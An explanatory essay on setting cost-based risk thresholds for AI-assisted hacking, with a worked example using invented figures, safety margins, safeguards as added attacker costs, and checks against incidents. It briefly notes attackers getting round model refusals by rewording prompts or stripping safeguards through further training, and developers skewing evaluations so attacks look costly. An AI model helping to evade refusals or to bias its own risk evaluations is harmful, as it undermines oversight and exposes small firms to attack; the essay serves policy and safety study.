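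SB 53 fits its category only loosely, because it concerns how severe one incident could be, while expected harm also depends on how often incidents happen. The difference matters most for small victims. Irregular's 50-person firm is not a hardened target, and an attack on it would not cause severe harm or $1 billion in damage. Version 2.0 of Google's framework covered attacks on such firms directly. Among the current triggers, the EU Code's reference to lower barriers comes closest, but it is only part of a risk defined by large-scale, sophisticated attacks.

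## How a cost-based threshold could be set and tested

Google DeepMind's former threshold for hacking gave the size of the fall in cost that mattered. To apply such a rule, a developer also has to decide which attacks to price, what to compare them with and how to allow for error. The full procedure has eight steps:

1. Choose reference attacks and the attackers who might carry them out.
2. Fix the baseline and estimate what each attack costs there.
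3. Measure the cost with the model, including labour and failed attempts.
4. Convert the change in cost into a change in the break-even value and the target set.
5. Set the trigger, the size of change that requires action.
6. Add a safety margin.
7. Attach safeguards.
8. Compare the forecasts with real incidents.

### Published proposals

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes limits on risk from limits on capability. A risk threshold sets how much harm, at what probability, is too much. For example, the limit might be that the chance of criminals using a model to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold is a model capability that requires extra safeguards.

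Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They also argue that regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable.

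A cost threshold falls between a capability threshold and a risk threshold. It is more closely tied to harm than a capability threshold, because few criminals will use a model to carry out an attack if doing so costs $10 million. It is also easier to apply than a risk threshold, since evaluators can measure what an attack costs without knowing how many gangs exist.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, advises developers to set thresholds conservatively and leave room for models to become cheaper and easier to use before the next review. Its own two thresholds for hacking do not use cost. One covers models that can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, and the other covers models that change attackers' methods faster than defences develop.

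In the center's later paper, Jackson and colleagues criticise companies' thresholds for using undefined words such as "meaningful", leaving the baseline unclear and treating risk as a yes-or-no matter. They also found a few thresholds that refer to cost or time. Magic, an AI coding company, set one at a tenfold cut in what an expert attacker pays to find zero-days or break critical infrastructure. Meta's framework covers automated attacks that cost "significantly less" than the same service on the black market. In 2023, OpenAI proposed a threshold at which a model more than doubles a hacker's productivity on key tasks. OpenAI later dropped it, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

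### Choosing the attacks and the baseline

The reference attacks could come from a basket like the one Rodriguez and colleagues assembled. They intend the basket to change as attackers adopt new methods. Jackson and colleagues warn that companies focus too much on novel attacks and may miss AI's effect on common ones. A basket should therefore include extorting a small firm as well as sabotaging a power network.

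Evaluators also have to specify the attacker, because an amateur, a gang and an intelligence service would pay different amounts for the same attack. A cost-based threshold suits gangs best. For a state with only one chance at its target, the developer would need a separate threshold based on the probability of success.

The developer should set the baseline before testing, for example as the tools available in a particular year. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* estimates baseline risk from historical rates, incident reports and expert review. It also describes a test of one reviewer, who received 12 probabilities, 3 of which had been falsified along with the reasons for them. A developer could include false cost figures in the same way to check how carefully its reviewers work.

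Meta's comparison uses black-market asking prices, which researchers can observe. But those prices will fall as sellers adopt AI. A new model might then appear to add little, because earlier models had already made the service cheap.

The following example uses invented figures to illustrate the rest of the procedure. Without AI, an organised gang (OC3) spends an average of $400,000 for each successful extortion of a mid-sized company. The break-even value is therefore $400,000, and 500 companies are each worth more than that to the gang.

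### Measuring the cost with the model

Evaluators give the model to people as skilled as the gang and pay for 50 attempts against a simulated company. Each attempt costs $10,000 ($8,000 for computing and $2,000 for labour), so all 50 cost $500,000. Five succeed, so the expected cost per success is $100,000, a quarter of the cost without the model.

Ignoring the failed attempts would give a cost of $10,000 and a fortyfold cut. Ignoring labour would give $80,000 and a fivefold cut.

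The break-even value falls from $400,000 to $100,000. If the number of targets worth more than *v* is proportional to 1/*v*, the number of companies worth attacking grows from 500 to 2,000.

Five successes are too few for a precise estimate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from 3.3 to 21.8 per cent, so a success might cost between $46,000 and $300,000, and the model might have cut the cost by a factor of between 1.3 and 8.7. Raman and colleagues suggest that developers compare the threshold with either the average estimate or, more cautiously, the upper end of the interval. If the interval includes the threshold, they recommend a larger test.

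### Setting the trigger and adding margins

Following Koessler and colleagues, a regulator could choose the trigger by working backwards from harm. Suppose gangs successfully attack one in ten of their worthwhile targets each year, and each additional victim loses $200,000. If attacks became ten times cheaper, the number of worthwhile targets would grow from 500 to 5,000 and successful attacks from 50 to 500. The 450 additional victims would lose $90 million a year. If the regulator decides that this is the most society should accept, it would set the trigger at a tenfold cut in the cost of an attack.

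The limit for one type of attack has to be lower than the limit for all types together. Koessler and colleagues give an example from the US space industry, which used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers during a rocket launch and later replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. Similarly, a regulator who would accept $900 million of added damage from ten types of attack could allow $90 million for each.

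The measured fourfold cut falls short of the trigger, as does the upper estimate of 8.7. However, attackers may get more out of the model than the evaluators did, and computing may become cheaper before the next review. Irregular recommends a buffer for attackers' better tools but does not specify its size. Suppose the developer allows a factor of 2 for better elicitation and a factor of 3 for falling prices. The adjusted cut is then

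4 × 2 × 3 = 24.

At that rate, a successful attack would cost about $16,700. The developer therefore treats the tenfold trigger as reached, although the raw measurement was only fourfold.

Multiplying the three numbers assumes that both margins apply to the whole cost. If labour stayed at $20,000 per success, the adjusted cost would be $20,000 + $80,000/6, or about $33,000. That would be a twelvefold cut, which still passes the trigger. If labour made up more than 28 per cent of the measured cost, the adjusted cut would be less than tenfold.

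The margins can also overlap. If a better tool saves money by using fewer tokens, the developer could count that saving under both elicitation and falling prices. To estimate the elicitation margin separately, the developer could pay a second team to try to beat the first team's cost at the same prices.

An error in the baseline could also change the result. If gangs really spend only $150,000 per success without AI, the adjusted cost reduction is ninefold, which is below the trigger.

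Jackson and colleagues would prefer a probability to a yes-or-no verdict. With both margins applied to the whole cost, the test's confidence interval becomes an 8-fold to 52-fold cut, so a cut of less than tenfold is possible but unlikely. A developer gives the regulator more information by reporting the whole range than by reporting only that the model crossed the trigger.

### How long a threefold price margin lasts

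*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) provides the best support for the price margin. It combines benchmark results with prices from April 2024 to November 2025, and finds that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, a threefold margin would last about six to eight months.

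Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms, which let models do the same task with fewer operations. Algorithmic progress at this rate would use up the margin in a year, even if hardware prices and competition had no further effect.

Token prices suggest a somewhat slower fall. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the median price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. That is roughly a fourfold drop each year, so a threefold margin would last between nine and ten months. But token prices don't account for how many tokens a task needs, and newer models often use more.

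Prices for the most advanced abilities may fall much faster. On the science test, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest. If the cost of difficult hacking tasks falls at the faster rate, a threefold margin lasts less than four months, and a developer that reviews its models every six months needs a margin of about 5.6-fold.

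The cost of running the leading models is rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because they are getting larger and doing more reasoning. A new model might therefore make an attack possible at a price few criminals can afford, but that price could then fall quickly.

These estimates include savings from switching to newer models, which would have their own tests. For example, a test of GPT-6.2 Astra showed that it broke into Zero Energy for 61 per cent less than its predecessor. The price of using one existing model probably falls more slowly, so a threefold margin may be generous if the developer tests every new release, though less so if attackers can switch to another company's cheaper, untested model.

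### Safeguards as costs

A developer can use more than one trigger. Koessler and colleagues describe industries that set two limits on risk. Risk above the higher limit is unacceptable, and a company must reduce risk between the two until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. In the British nuclear industry, for example, a member of the public's yearly risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

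For hacking, an adjusted threefold cut in attackers' costs might require the developer to do more testing and report to its board, while a tenfold cut might require it to restrict access. Raman and colleagues similarly recommend that small increases in capability prompt further investigation but not count as intolerable.

Safeguards work partly by making attacks more expensive. If a model refuses a request, the attacker has to spend time rewording it. If the developer bans the account, the attacker has to get another, and identity checks raise the price of a new account.

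These costs matter most when each attempt is cheap. Suppose the hacker who attacked 1,200 websites in 2026 had needed a new $20 account for every five sites. The 240 accounts would have cost $4,800 and raised his cost per breach from $50 to $98. If identity checks had raised the price of an account to $500, each breach would have cost $1,250.

The same checks would hardly affect the gang in the worked example. Even if it needed a new $500 account for every attempt, its cost per success would rise only from $100,000 to $105,000. To make expensive attacks much more costly, the developer has to stop attempts after the attacker has paid for most of the work.

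Suppose monitoring stops some attempts just before they succeed, so each one still costs the gang the full amount. At the adjusted cost of $16,700 per success, the developer would have to stop 58 per cent of otherwise successful attempts to raise the cost to $40,000, the level of the tenfold trigger. To restore the original $400,000, it would have to stop about 96 per cent. Refusing at the first message would raise the cost much less, because the gang would lose almost nothing and could try again.

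The best alternative model limits how much safeguards can achieve. If the gang could use an open-weight model at $60,000 per success, no restriction on the new model could raise the gang's cost above that amount. The attack would still cost just over a seventh of the baseline, so the government would have to rely more on better defences and policing.

Raman and colleagues argue that developers should leave safeguards out of some threshold calculations, because attackers can get around them with carefully worded prompts or remove them by further training. Developers could therefore first measure an attacker's cost per success against the model without safeguards, to decide whether it needs them. They could then pay skilled testers to attack the model with safeguards on, and check whether the cost per success had risen enough.

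An open-weight release needs a stricter threshold because the developer cannot monitor users or withdraw the model. For biological and chemical weapons, Raman and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for open-weight models well below expert ability, for example halfway to it. An equivalent rule for hacking might set the threshold at a fivefold change in costs instead of a tenfold one.

### Checking the threshold against incidents

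In the example, the measured fourfold cut implies that successful attacks will rise from 50 a year to 200 if nothing else changes. The developer should record this forecast before releasing the model. If only 60 attacks succeed the following year, ordinary variation could explain the rise, because yearly counts that average 50 often differ from that average by 10 or more.

If there were fewer attacks than predicted, the cost estimate could still be right. The safeguards may have worked, criminals may have been slow to adopt the model, or gangs may have had too few people to launder money. To tell these explanations apart, the developer would need to know how many attacks gangs attempted, what they spent and which models they used. Koessler and colleagues also recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm, which are more common than disasters and so provide evidence sooner.

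If the cost estimate was right but the attack forecast was wrong, the regulator should revise the assumed link between cost and attacks. For example, if gangs successfully attack only one in 30 of the newly worthwhile targets, a tenfold cut in cost adds 150 attacks and $30 million of damage, and the trigger could be higher. But one year with few attacks would be weak evidence for raising it.

Some events should prompt a new test before the next scheduled review. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes explicit triggers for re-evaluation, because further training can weaken a model's safeguards after release. For a cost threshold, triggers could include a large price cut, a new tool that makes the model much better at hacking, or a reliable way around its refusals.

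### Four kinds of trigger

A cut relative to a baseline is one possible trigger. The table applies four designs to the worked example. Each limit corresponds to the same tenfold cut, so the raw result triggers none of them and the adjusted result triggers all four.

| Trigger | Limit | Measured result | Result with margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute cost ceiling | A success costs less than $40,000 | $100,000 | $16,700 |
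| Ratio to baseline | Tenfold cut | Fourfold | 24-fold |
| Growth of the target set | 4,500 more targets | 1,500 more | 11,500 more |
| Expected annual harm | $90 million more damage | $30 million more | $230 million more |

An absolute ceiling needs the least information, because evaluators measure only the cost of an attack with the model. They can set the ceiling at what a particular type of attacker can afford. Magic's policy includes a limit of this kind, which a model crosses if it would give a talented computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. A ceiling works poorly for attacks that were already cheap, such as mass phishing, which would fall below a $40,000 limit even without AI.

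A ratio separates the effect of AI from the original cost of the attack, but it doesn't show how common or damaging the attack is. Koessler and colleagues recommend expressing increases in risk in absolute terms, noting that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a threefold cut in the cost of ransomware could do more harm than a tenfold cut in the cost of an attack that almost nobody wants to carry out.

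Growth of the target set, the companies worth attacking, is the most direct test of whether small firms are losing the protection they get from a scarcity of attackers. The result depends heavily on how value is assumed to be distributed across companies. With the margins included, growth ranges from about fivefold to 576-fold across the three curves used earlier. Evaluators could reduce this uncertainty by counting real companies of different sizes and estimating what a gang could extract from each.

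Expected annual harm comes closest to what a regulator wants to limit. SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* argues that it is also a more concrete basis for agreement than a capability threshold. But the study's human and simulated experts sometimes gave estimates of the increase in risk that differed more than tenfold. With a tenfold error, the $230 million in the example could really be $23 million, well below the limit.

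A ratio is therefore the most practical trigger for testing each new model, provided the regulator bases its level on estimated harm and revises it as the data improve. An absolute ceiling would be a useful second trigger because it still works if researchers disagree about the baseline.

### Baselines that move

The most serious objection to a ratio is that successive cost cuts can add up without any release crossing the threshold if developers compare each release with the latest public model. If four releases in a row each halve the cost of an attack, none comes near a tenfold cut, but together they make the attack 16 times cheaper.

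This is the "boiling frog" problem again, which Raman and colleagues call a "slippery slope". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers do not share a common baseline. Koessler and colleagues note that each company could behave recklessly because it expects its competitors to.

A fixed baseline prevents this, but if a public model already makes attacks 12 times cheaper than they were without AI, a new model that adds nothing would still set off the tenfold trigger. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats an open model as adding minimal risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and available elsewhere.

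Developers could resolve this by reporting both comparisons. Comparison with the fixed baseline would show whether attacks had become dangerously cheap, and comparison with public models would show how much restricting one release could help. If the total change from the baseline passes the trigger but the new model adds little to it, the developer may have little reason to withhold the model, but the government has a strong reason to strengthen defences.

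A fixed baseline also becomes harder to check over time, because fewer hackers will work without AI. Researchers should record the hours and skills that each reference attack requires now, and later adjust only the wages.

### Tests that a developer can influence

A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to make attacks look expensive. It could choose poor tools, let hopeless runs continue or pick reference attacks that the model handles badly. If it calculates computing costs from its own list price, it could halve the measured computing saving by doubling the price.

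Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk thresholds give companies an incentive to produce low estimates. They suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to use outside assessors. Companies could also split an attack into stages and give each stage to a different assessor, so that nobody can easily adjust an answer to reach a desired total.

An outside body should choose the reference attacks for cost tests and set a standard price for computing. Evaluators should publish how much they spent on unsolved tasks and let an independent team try to lower the cost. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which between 51 and 78 per cent of experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds.

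Gundlach and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish the cost of running benchmarks and take it into account. This would make unusual spending easier to notice, although a developer could still hide an effective method that it never used in the test.

### Attackers and defenders who adapt

Averaging costs across attack methods can understate a model's effect, because attackers can switch to the cheapest method. Suppose a gang can extort a company in either of two ways, each costing $400,000, and a new model cuts the cost of one to $20,000. The average falls to $210,000, slightly less than a twofold cut, but the gang will use the cheaper method and cut its cost twentyfold.

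Attackers may switch to methods that have become cheaper, just as shoppers switch to cheaper goods, a problem economists face when they measure inflation. Evaluators can account for this by grouping attack methods by objective and using the lowest estimated cost in each group. The lowest of many uncertain estimates is often too low, so evaluators should test the cheapest method again before they act on the result.

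Limits on how developers train models raise a similar problem, because a single number can miss important changes in what a model can do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal for companies to base common limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training. Kaplan points out that this measure does not depend on the later stage, which teaches models skills such as writing code. A model could therefore become much better at hacking with no change in its pretraining loss.

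Better defences can also offset a fall in the price of an attempt. Evaluators can account for this by running the reference attacks against systems with only the defences that companies now have installed. They should test a typical small firm separately from a well-protected one.

Raman and colleagues suggest that thresholds should reflect how quickly society can defend itself. Software updates are usually faster and cheaper than physical defences against biological weapons, so they think a more flexible threshold may make sense for hacking. That argument is weaker for small firms that go years without updating their systems.

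### Publishing the results

Criminals could learn from a detailed report which attack has become cheap and which model to use for it. Developers could reduce this risk by publishing how much a model cuts the cost of a whole group of attacks, without naming the cheapest method. They could give the full records to regulators and independent assessors, who need them to check the result.

Criminals can also learn from their own attacks. The hacker who attacked online shops could see how often his agents succeeded and what each breach cost. Keeping all the results secret would do little to stop someone like him, but it would leave small firms unaware that they had become worth attacking.
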